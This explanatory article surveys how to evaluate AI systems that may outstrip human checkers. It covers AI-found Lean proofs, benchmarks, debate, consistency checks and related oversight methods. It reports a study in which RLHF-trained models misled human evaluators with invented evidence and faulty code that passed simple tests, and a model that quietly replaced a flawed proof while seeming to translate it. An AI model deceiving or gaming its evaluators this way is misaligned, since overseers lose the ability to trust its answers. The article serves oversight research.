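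A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how this can happen. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 when *x* is 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). If the only test is whether Lean accepts the result, a model can repair or replace an argument while appearing to translate it.

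Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If they did, mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the theorem is true are reading an argument that Lean has not checked.

#### Yang–Mills

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known fundamental forces. The prize problem is to prove that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a *mass gap*, which rules out massless particles. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of existence but said nothing new about the mass gap.

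A committee of five outside physicists said on 10 November that it was satisfied. According to Mint, they had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Their position is reasonable if they were vouching only for the theorem, because a reader can compare a formal statement with a problem without following the proof.

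But the mathematical physicist Peter Woit doubts that OpenAI proved the right statement. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description of the problem excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes further properties, such as the mass gap. He thinks OpenAI proved only weak existence. Rerunning the kernel would not resolve this, because Woit could accept every line of the Lean code and still deny that it solves half of the prize problem. The committee has since released the written proof along with assessments of OpenAI's related claims, some of which Woit calls highly incomplete in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. His posts are openly hostile to OpenAI, but the exclusion he quotes is in the official text and needs an answer.

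#### The Riemann Hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. If this conjecture, the Riemann Hypothesis, is true, mathematicians can estimate much more precisely how many primes there are below a given number. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no ordinary paper.

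There is unusually good evidence here that the formal statement is the intended one. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's definition exactly, so nobody had adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Alpöge also proved a more general version for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

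The Lean and Mathlib communities stated on 21 November that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the checkers they used, including Lean's official kernel and others written in different languages. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that an independent rebuild on a computer with no network connection reproduced the proof file byte for byte. Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors.

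On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The mathematician Daniel Litt thinks the proof is extremely likely to be correct but says no human understands it yet. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes proofs as a source of both certainty and understanding, and so far this one has provided only certainty.

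### Crediting the system

A single win at chess may be luck, but nobody finds a valid proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by luck. Even one such proof is therefore good evidence of mathematical ability. It does not show whose ability, since the ideas may have come from the model, the people directing it or earlier mathematicians.

The fact that nobody understands the proof can help show Claude's ability. Alpöge says he released it before mastering much of the mathematics around it, so he probably did not supply those parts himself. According to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he worked with Claude for about six weeks, steering the search while Claude proposed and developed arguments. He says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. His account is plausible, but he works for the company that makes Claude, and IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove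 Riemann Hypothesis* notes that he did not say which version he used. For now, the evidence supports crediting the two of them jointly.

The mathematician Terence Tao discussed the general problem in a 2026 lecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarise. Companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost. Outsiders usually can't tell how much people helped or how much of the solution was already in the literature. OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes work gives more of this information than most, so readers can see how much each item matters.

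People helped the AI agents in several ways. OpenAI's researchers chose the problem after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that singularities can form. When one group solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents onto Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used an AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and share them. The agents did the mathematics, but the result does not show that they would have succeeded if they had been given only the question.

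How much the proof relied on earlier work is harder to judge. On 10 September, the European Mathematical Society (2026) said that the proof followed a strategy closely related to one by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. According to the Chinese outlet IT之家, several groups of experts had told Scientific American by mid-October that it probably did not. Someone has to understand a proof before anyone can say how original it is, so the limited understanding of this one makes it harder to credit the system.

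There is also a dispute about whether OpenAI drew on other mathematicians' work. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster, who had been using AI tools to work on the Euler equations with Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denied this. It first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Two days later, it said its investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have affected the result. Nobody can test either account by examining the proof.

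About 10,000 agents worked at once, and they reached the solution 88 hours after the first ones started. Writing and checking the Lean version took GPT-6 Astra another 17 hours. Across all the problems OpenAI attempted, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's Noam Brown guesses that having the agents work together accounted for less than 10% of the success, but the company has not run the comparisons needed to test this.

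OpenAI says it tried all the open Millennium problems and a few others, which gives some idea of the failures. But it moved agents away from the other problems partway through, so those were not full attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a more open approach by the mathematician Johannes Schmitt, whose paper labels every paragraph as written by a human or an AI and links to the prompts. Doing the same for Navier–Stokes would be much harder, since OpenAI says the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, but even a sample of them would help.

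Even if the system deserved full credit for a proof, that would not show it was superhuman. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem description, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. If so, the system did work that capable people could have done but didn't. Mathematicians are still reading a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, proving that theorem did not require superhuman ability either, though the AI-assisted proof may still have taken far less time.

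### Measuring a rate

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark measures how often systems succeed on problems chosen in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős problems, picked what he considered the most interesting and difficult of the 652 still open. The benchmark states them as 68 conjectures in Lean. A system gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture without human guidance, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Comparator checks the proofs.

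Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%) and four other models solved none. If the 68 were a random sample of such problems, Astra's true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. A model that solved none could still have a success rate as high as about 4%, so these scores alone do not show that Astra is better than the others.

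Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying software. These do not count towards its score, but they show how reliably it could repeat a success.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
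| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's solutions to problems 74 and 126 were clearly not flukes. Its success on the other three was less consistent across attempts, and readers could not tell the difference from an announcement of a single success. Such an announcement might also mislead them about the cost. The two solutions in the official run cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. Including the further attempts, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on five solutions.

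The 3% score depends partly on the budget and probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while writing it in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the written proof could cite. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Future models may learn those solutions in training, so Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends.

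A success rate on open problems does not compare AI with human mathematicians either. Bloom excluded every problem that people had solved, however hard it had been, so the human score on the original list was zero by design. The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom also describe, instead used problems that its contributors had solved but never published. In the second round, expert referees gave at least one of four AI systems a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. This shows that AI can do much of what those mathematicians had done, but not whether it can go further, because people had already solved every problem on the list.

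## How can answers be judged with neither an answer key nor a proof?

A proof checker cannot confirm a diagnosis or a business plan, and the evaluator may have no answer key for either. The easiest option is to ask people whether the answer looks right.

### Approval and correctness

Companies train most language models partly on such judgements, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. A rating records whether an answer looked correct to the rater, so a model can improve its ratings either by giving correct answers more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

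Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these happens. They trained small models on two tasks that had reliable answer keys. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program worked, and could run their own tests. In both tasks, they judged the models' work from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

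| Task | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, trained on ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved. In the second row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models picked misleading evidence from the passage or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

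In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of this result may come from major bugs in the training setup, which made it unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not deny that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they do not challenge the error rates from before RLHF, when evaluators were already wrong in 31% to 43% of cases. More time would presumably have helped the evaluators, but an examinee far more capable than its evaluators could make any practical time limit too short.

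People can also prefer the less reliable of two systems. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of an assistant, one of which was much better at keeping to a correct answer when the user pushed back. Participants rated that version significantly lower than the other three for respect and satisfaction, although the quality of the finished writing did not differ significantly. This result and the persuasion experiments, in which people could hardly tell which speakers were making false claims, suggest that an evaluator should ask people for something narrower than an overall verdict.

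### Asking only whether a specific error is real

Checking one disputed step of a long proof is far easier than confirming the whole. A *witness of error* is a short demonstration that an answer is wrong, such as a counterexample or a failing test, which a judge can check without following the rest of the answer. Marro and colleagues base a method of testing on this difference, which they call critique-resilient benchmarking. An answer counts as correct until a critic produces a witness that a judge with limited time accepts. The models under test set the questions, answer them and criticise each other's answers:

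1. One model, the benchmarker, writes a question and its own answer to it.
2. The other models look for faults in the question and in that answer. If any such criticism holds up, the question is out.
3. A second model, the answerer, attempts the question.
4. The benchmarker either accepts the attempt or submits a critique with a witness.
5. The two models can debate the critique for up to five turns each.
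6. The remaining models vote on it. A unanimous verdict stands, and people decide the other cases.

The answerer wins if the benchmarker accepts the answer or the critique fails. It loses if the critique succeeds or if it gives no answer. A critique can also succeed by showing that the answer leaves out too much for anyone to check it in the time available. The test therefore measures the ability to give answers that are both correct and checkable, so a system that found the correct answer but could not explain how would lose.

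Nobody has to say in advance how hard a question is. Marro and colleagues estimate difficulty from the results, using the model

Pr(success) = σ(*β* − *θ*), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

Here *β* is the answerer's strength, *θ* is the question's difficulty, and σ turns the difference between them into the probability that the answer survives. That probability is 50% when *β* and *θ* are equal, 88% when *β* is greater by 2, and 12% when it is smaller by 2. This is the Elo formula with the question as the opponent and a different scale, on which a difference of 2.3 corresponds to 400 Elo points. Difficulty has two parts, *θ* = *α* + *δ*, where *α* is the same for all questions by one benchmarker and *δ* varies from question to question.

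An answer may survive because the question was easy or because the critic missed a mistake, and the formula cannot determine which. Marro and colleagues considered scoring setting questions and finding faults separately, but the results could not distinguish them, so *α* covers both.

They tried the method on eight language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven models attempted it. This produced 352 questions and 2,464 attempts, of which 1,897 remained after the check for faulty questions. The answerer won about 65% of these. Scores fitted to part of the data correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes in the rest, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome.

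The scores also ranked the models in much the same order as three existing mathematics competitions did. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.82 and 0.85. However, four of the eight models scored at least 81% in every competition, while the other four scored at most 28%. Even a method that separated these two groups and then ranked the models within each group at random would get an average correlation of 0.76. The experiment therefore shows that the method can tell strong models from weak ones, but gives little evidence about whether it can rank the strongest, which it would have to do to support a claim of superhuman capability.

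People with master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science spent about 90 hours judging claims, mostly in preliminary work. They could use any tools they liked, including language models. In the main run, the panel of models unanimously upheld 566 critiques of answers and rejected 10. People judged the remaining 44, plus 17 claims about questions. They only settled disagreements among the models, so an error that every model on the panel shared would never have reached them.

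To test whether a weak judge would be good enough, Marro and colleagues replaced the human verdicts with those of each model in turn. The rankings hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.98 even when GPT-3.5 was the judge. But people had decided so few cases that a different judge could not have changed the rankings much. A separate analysis provides better evidence. It treated the judgments of GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than any of the eight, as correct. By that standard, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of questions correctly, but its verdicts on critiques were right 95% of the time.

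People seem to be able to judge such claims too. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. Experts reviewed all 29 and confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge had objected that a proof left out a case the proposition did not ask for. These figures don't measure how many errors went unflagged.

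The method assumes that a short piece of evidence can show a wrong answer to be wrong, and that some critic can find that evidence. Marro and colleagues say that mathematics and programming largely meet the first condition and that questions of taste or ethics may not. An answer that survives may still contain an error that other critics, or the same critics with a larger budget, would have found. No one has shown that the method works on an examinee that surpasses all humans. Marro and colleagues say they could not study superhuman evaluation directly, so they used weak models as a substitute for human judges, and their sample questions would suit a university exam.

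### Debate

The idea of having AI systems expose each other's mistakes goes back to *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. It proposed that two systems argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, who picks the winner. The researchers hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to refute one.

Suppose two accountants disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices. The judge has no time to add them up, so he asks each accountant for separate totals for the first and second halves of the pile. If their grand totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks such a half and asks them to split it in half again. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single invoice, which he reads himself. If at least one of them did the sum honestly, he has found out which accountant was wrong about that invoice by checking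 only one document in 1,024.

Debate resembles interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, and in theory it is just as powerful. An early difficulty was that the honest side might need an impossible amount of computation to win. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras showed in 2024 that for a broad class of problems the honest side needs only a manageable amount, even against an opponent with far more computing power. Marro and colleagues cite this result to support their own method, because the judge can settle the dispute without being able to solve the problem.

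Ordinary arguments are not always as easy to divide into parts as a pile of invoices. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can make a long argument in which every step looks plausible. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and that some step is therefore wrong, but be unable to say which. The accountants avoid this problem because each has a subtotal for every part of the pile and can see where the other's figure differs.

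Experiments on debate between language models have given mixed results. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue about a story that the judge could not read, though the debaters could show the judge verified quotations from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker language models as judges of stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, logic and programming. Debate worked better than listening to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, however, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

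This matters for superhuman systems because their advantage would often lie in better reasoning, not in having read something the judge hasn't. Debaters can quote a text the judge hasn't read, but they may have no comparable way to convey an insight the judge cannot follow. None of these experiments used debaters that were better than all humans at the task.

### Answers that cannot all be right

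A person who cannot check any single answer can sometimes notice that two answers contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 60% chance that a merger will go through this year and, when asked separately, a 55% chance that it will not. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. The errors in the two answers must therefore total at least 15 percentage points, so at least one answer is wrong by 7.5 points or more. The evaluator can work out this minimum error without knowing anything about the merger or waiting to see what happens, but cannot tell which answer is wrong or whether both are.

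The same contradiction would cost the forecaster money. If he considers these probabilities fair prices, he should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if the merger goes through and 55p for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of them will pay out, so he spends £1.15 to receive £1.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a method for testing AI systems. The method looks for violations of rules that any correct set of answers must obey. In chess, for example, swapping the colours of all the pieces, turning the board round and letting the other side move produces the same position from the opposite point of view, so the player to move should have the same chances in both. Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human, usually gave matching evaluations to equivalent positions,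 but it occasionally judged one version good for the player to move and the other bad.

Their forecasting tests used language models. A sporting record cannot get worse over time, so a forecast for 2030 should be at least as good as the forecast for 2028. GPT-4's forecasts sometimes broke this rule. In a third set of tests, on legal decisions, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a crime to his record.

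This is the only method here that researchers have clearly tried on a superhuman system. The chess result also shows that a contradiction proves little about overall ability. Leela was wrong about at least one position in each contradictory pair, but it would still beat any grandmaster. The attack on KataGo likewise exposed a real mistake in a program that was generally much better than people.

Passing the checks proves even less. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts himself about whether an event will happen, but his forecasts are useless. Consistency can still be informative among systems built to forecast accurately. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues measured how much a trader could earn from each forecaster's contradictions. The more consistent forecasters also tended to get better Brier scores once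 the outcomes were known. This relationship might disappear if developers trained models to pass the checks, since it is easier to make answers consistent than accurate.

Agreement is even weaker evidence when all the answers come from the same model, because a model that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer a hundred times. Some developers train models by asking the same question many times and rewarding the most common answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

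Comparing different models reduces this problem but does not remove it. Marro and colleagues looked for pairs of answers to the same question that had both survived criticism but could not both be right. They found 160 among 3,779 pairs, or about 4%. The rate was between 14% and 18% in pairs that included GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% among the four strongest models. Those four models would show a low rate if they were nearly always right, but also if they made the same mistakes.

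### Specialists who can only rule things out

The methods so far find errors but don't estimate how often a system is right. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate accuracy using experts who cannot answer the questions themselves.

Suppose a patient with chest pain has four possible diagnoses: a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung, a spasm of the gullet and a panic attack. Nobody available can decide among all four, but four specialists can each confirm or rule out one of them. A cardiologist, for example, can say whether it is a heart attack. For each patient, the evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the patient has the condition in that specialist's field. About a quarter of the time, the specialist says yes, and the evaluator has the correct answer. Otherwise, the evaluator learns only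 that one of the diagnoses is wrong.

Suppose the AI system is right in a proportion *A* of cases, and consider the cases in which the specialist says no. When the system is right, it has never chosen the option that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the three wrong options, and because the evaluator picked the specialist at random, there is a one-in-three chance that this is the one ruled out. The proportion of cases in which the system avoids the ruled-out option is therefore

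*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*) × 2/3

Rearranging gives

*A* = 3*q* − 2

With *K* options instead of four, the formula is *A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

Suppose there are 1,000 patients, and the specialists say no in 750 cases. If the system avoids the diagnosis they ruled out in 675 of these, *q* is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 70%. A system that chose at random would avoid it in about three-quarters of the 750 cases, or roughly 562, which gives an estimate of 25%, the correct figure for random choice.

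Each "no" is less informative than a correct answer would be. For a system that is right 70% of the time, the evaluator needs about 3.9 times as many ruled-out options as known answers to estimate its accuracy equally precisely. Yin and colleagues show how to combine "yes" and "no" cases. In this example, the 250 "yes" and 750 "no" cases together are about as informative as 440 patients with a known diagnosis, and the standard error is about 2 percentage points.

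The specialist must be chosen at random. If experts could choose which option to rule out, they might pick the most obviously wrong one. Any competent system would avoid that option too, so *q* would be close to 1 and the formula would give an accuracy near 100% even for a system that was often wrong.

The method also assumes that specialists are reliable within their own fields. Suppose the system is always right, but each specialist wrongly says no for one in ten patients who have the condition. About 3% of the "no" verdicts will then rule out the correct diagnosis, and because the formula multiplies this error by three, the perfect system will appear only 90% accurate. A system that was better at cardiology than the cardiologist would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with the cardiologist. The method can therefore recognise a system that combines the knowledge of several fields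 better than any one person, but not one that surpasses the specialists at their own work.

The method also needs a list of options that includes the correct answer, which open research questions rarely have. Yin and colleagues tested it on popular language-model benchmarks and on financial and medical questions. Benchmarks with answer keys make it possible to check whether the estimates are accurate, but they do not include questions beyond all human experts.

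### A weaker engine as judge of chess champions

Specialists in this scheme have to be right almost every time. Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko instead used a judge that was often wrong and hoped its mistakes would average out. They wanted to compare world chess champions from different eras, many of whom never met.

In *Computers choose*, Guid and Bratko (2006) used the chess program Crafty to analyse more than 37,000 positions from the title matches of 14 champions. For each position, they took Crafty's evaluation of the move it rated highest and subtracted its evaluation of the champion's move. A champion's score was the average difference, so lower was better. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first. They noted that he tended to play simple positions, where mistakes are easier to avoid. When they adjusted for this, Vladimir Kramnik came first.

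Crafty was rated only about 2620, lower than many of the players it was judging. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that the method shows who played most like Crafty, not who played best. Crafty would get a perfect score, while much stronger engines would choose different moves and lose marks, so he expected the method to rank the top engines in roughly reverse order. In one of his examples from human games, Crafty, at the search depth used in the study, rated a winning move by Bobby Fischer 0.41 pawns worse than its own choice. In another, it marked a crushing move by Kasparov down by more than two pawns and did not rank it among its 20 best moves.

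Guid and Bratko replied with a calculation. Suppose each position has one best move and *n* inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability *p*, and the engine finds it with probability *c*. When either of them goes wrong, every inferior move is equally likely. The engine approves of the player's move if both find the best move or both make the same mistake, so its estimate of the player's accuracy is

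*p*′ = *pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)/*n*

They took an engine that finds the best move 70% of the time in positions with ten inferior moves:

| True accuracy of the player | The engine's estimate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 63.3% |
| 80% | 56.6% |
| 70% | 49.9% |

All the estimates are far too low, but the players are in the right order, and the player as strong as the engine gets no advantage. The formula preserves the order whenever *c* is greater than 1/(*n* + 1). With ten inferior moves, an engine that found the best move 10% of the time would therefore be good enough to rank the players, though the differences between them would be so small that detecting them would take an enormous number of positions.

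The calculation assumes that the engine and the players make their mistakes independently, but Riis disputes this. If Crafty judged a copy of itself, the formula would predict a score of 49.9%, but the real score would be 100%, because the copy would make the same mistakes. His examples from Fischer and Kasparov suggest a similar problem with human players. Crafty's errors were concentrated in positions that called for deep calculation, where the best players have the most opportunity to show their superiority.

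Guid and Bratko tested this by repeating the analysis with other engines. In 2008, Guid, Perez and Bratko examined how far Crafty's evaluations could be trusted, and found that even very shallow searches left the clearest differences between champions unchanged. Guid and Bratko's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* then reported results from three stronger engines. Like Crafty, all three ranked Capablanca above Max Euwe and Euwe above Wilhelm Steinitz at every search depth. This is good evidence that Capablanca did not come first merely because he played like Crafty.

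Closer comparisons did depend on which engine was the judge. Crafty put Anatoly Karpov ahead of Kasparov at every search depth, while Rybka 3, one of the strongest engines of the time, mostly put Kasparov ahead. Fischer also did significantly better when Rybka 3 was the judge, as Riis's example would suggest. Guid and Bratko conclude that an engine's style can affect the rankings, but only to a limited extent. They also say they had not fully solved the problem of comparing players who faced positions of different difficulty.

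So a weaker judge can detect large differences between players, at least human ones. Guid and Bratko made the judges stronger but kept the same players, so they did not test Riis's prediction about engines much stronger than the judge. Chess engines can be compared without such a judge because they can play each other. Someone who scored AlphaZero by comparing its moves with those of good human players would have marked it down for moving its queen to c1 instead of capturing with the rook.

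## Can a test be harder than anything its makers can solve?

Even a reliable judge cannot separate two strong systems by asking questions that both answer easily. METR's software tasks became too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. An evaluator who writes harder questions also has to know how hard they are, and test designers usually learn this by seeing who gets them right.

*Item response theory* is the usual statistical method for this. From one table of results, it estimates an ability *θ* for each examinee and a difficulty *b* for each question, or *item*:

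P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

This is the formula Marro and colleagues used, with an added slope *a*, which determines how sharply an item separates stronger examinees from weaker ones. The simplest version gives every item a slope of 1.

Suppose twelve models take such a test and none has an ability above 3. A model with an ability of 3 has about a 5% chance of solving an item of difficulty 6, and about two chances in a million of solving an item of difficulty 16. More likely than not, all twelve will fail both. The results for the two items are then identical, although the second is far harder. The formula fits a row of failures ever better as *b* increases, so the best estimate of the difficulty is infinite. A model that solves every item has an infinite estimated ability for the same reason. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, adds that all these estimates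 may change if a different group takes the test.

### Questions that nobody has answered

An evaluator can instead collect questions that people have already failed to answer. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with about three million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old, had many views and votes, and had no answers at all. One language model then tried to answer each question, and another estimated how likely that answer was to be right and how likely an expert was to solve the question. Filtering on these estimates left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose 500, on subjects from mathematics to mythology.

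There is no answer key, so language models first screen the answers for errors, and people review those that pass. The best model passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and reviewers confirmed that some of its answers were correct. Nie and colleagues warn that the screening is often wrong. They use it because models seem to improve faster at checking answers than at finding them, at least in their test on 500 questions with known answers.

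A question that thousands of people have read and nobody has answered is probably hard, though perhaps no expert saw it or thought it worth an afternoon's work. Human failure is also weak evidence of how much harder one unanswered question is than another. For example, people and AI systems have already solved some of the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, while others may stay open for decades. A model's score on such questions shows that it has done something people had not, but an evaluator cannot use the score to place the model on a scale of ability.

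### Starting from the answer

Anyone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the result, which may be too hard for everyone else to find. Finding them is an *inverse problem*, in which the solver sees a result and has to work out what produced it. Continuing a series of letters or numbers is another, since the solver has to find the rule behind the series. The maker of such a problem does not need to be able to solve it, but still needs a measure of its difficulty.

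One candidate is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A program of a few words can print "ab" a million times, but one that prints a million random letters has to list nearly all of them. No general method can calculate this length. Someone who finds a 40-bit program for an output knows that the output's complexity is at most 40 bits, but usually cannot rule out a shorter program. The measure also ignores running time, so a short program that takes a century counts as simpler than a slightly longer one that takes a second.

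The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes time. If a program *p* has a length of ℓ(*p*) bits and runs for τ(*p*) steps, then

Kt(*x*) = min [ℓ(*p*) + log₂ τ(*p*)]

where the minimum is over all programs that output *x*. A 40-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps costs 40 + 10 = 50 bits. If a 45-bit program produces the same output in 16 steps, it costs 45 + 4 = 49 bits, so Kt is at most 49.

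These bits correspond to the work of a blind search. There are 2^40 possible strings of 40 bits, so running each as a program for up to 1,024 steps takes at most 2^50 steps, or about 10^15. Each further bit doubles that maximum. A searcher who does not know the program's length or running time can start with a small budget of steps, share it among the possible programs, and keep increasing it. Levin showed that no general method for inverse problems is faster than this by more than a constant factor, though that factor may be huge.

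### From letter series to the anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used this idea in 1998 to build the C-test (C for comprehension). A computer generated letter series from short programs in a very simple language, and the complexity of the simplest program found for each series determined its difficulty. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes the definition of intelligence behind the C-test as the only formal one known to have produced a usable test.

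A series can usually continue in more than one way, so the C-test accepted only *unquestionable* items, for which every rule about as simple as the simplest one gives the same continuation. The series a, b, b, c, c fails this requirement because two about equally simple rules fit it but continue it differently. The next letter is c if the rule is to write the *n*th letter *n* times, and d if the rule is to write a once and each later letter twice. Showing one more letter would rule out one of them. A series that begins a, b, c, a is acceptable because every short program that fits it continues with b.

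*Tests of Machine Intelligence* also reports the criticism that the C-test is static, because the series does not respond to the examinee's actions. Hernández-Orallo had proposed an interactive version in 2000, partly to test systems that could not understand language, according to *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011). In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed an "anytime" test for humans, animals, machines and extraterrestrials. EarthSky explains that an examiner could stop this test at any moment and still have a score, which would be more accurate the longer the test had run. Such a test could not be tailored to the kind of examinee taking it, and one basic difficulty Hernández-Orallo and Dowe list is that evaluation is harder the less one knows about the examinee.

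### A language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo's 2026 test, C-test ONE, uses series again but runs the programs on a different computer. A program's length depends on the programming language. On the bare machine of the original C-test, a program for the months of the year would have to spell them all out. In C-test ONE, the computer is a small language model, the *reference model*, and a program is an instruction in English. "Months of the year" is then a short program, because the model can list the months without being given them.

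An item's difficulty is the length of the shortest hint that lets the reference model continue the series correctly after seeing its start, plus the logarithm of the running time. A hint's length is measured in bits, and words to which the model gives a lower probability add more. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits, and a word with a probability of 1 adds none. The running time is the number of tokens the model writes, including its reasoning.

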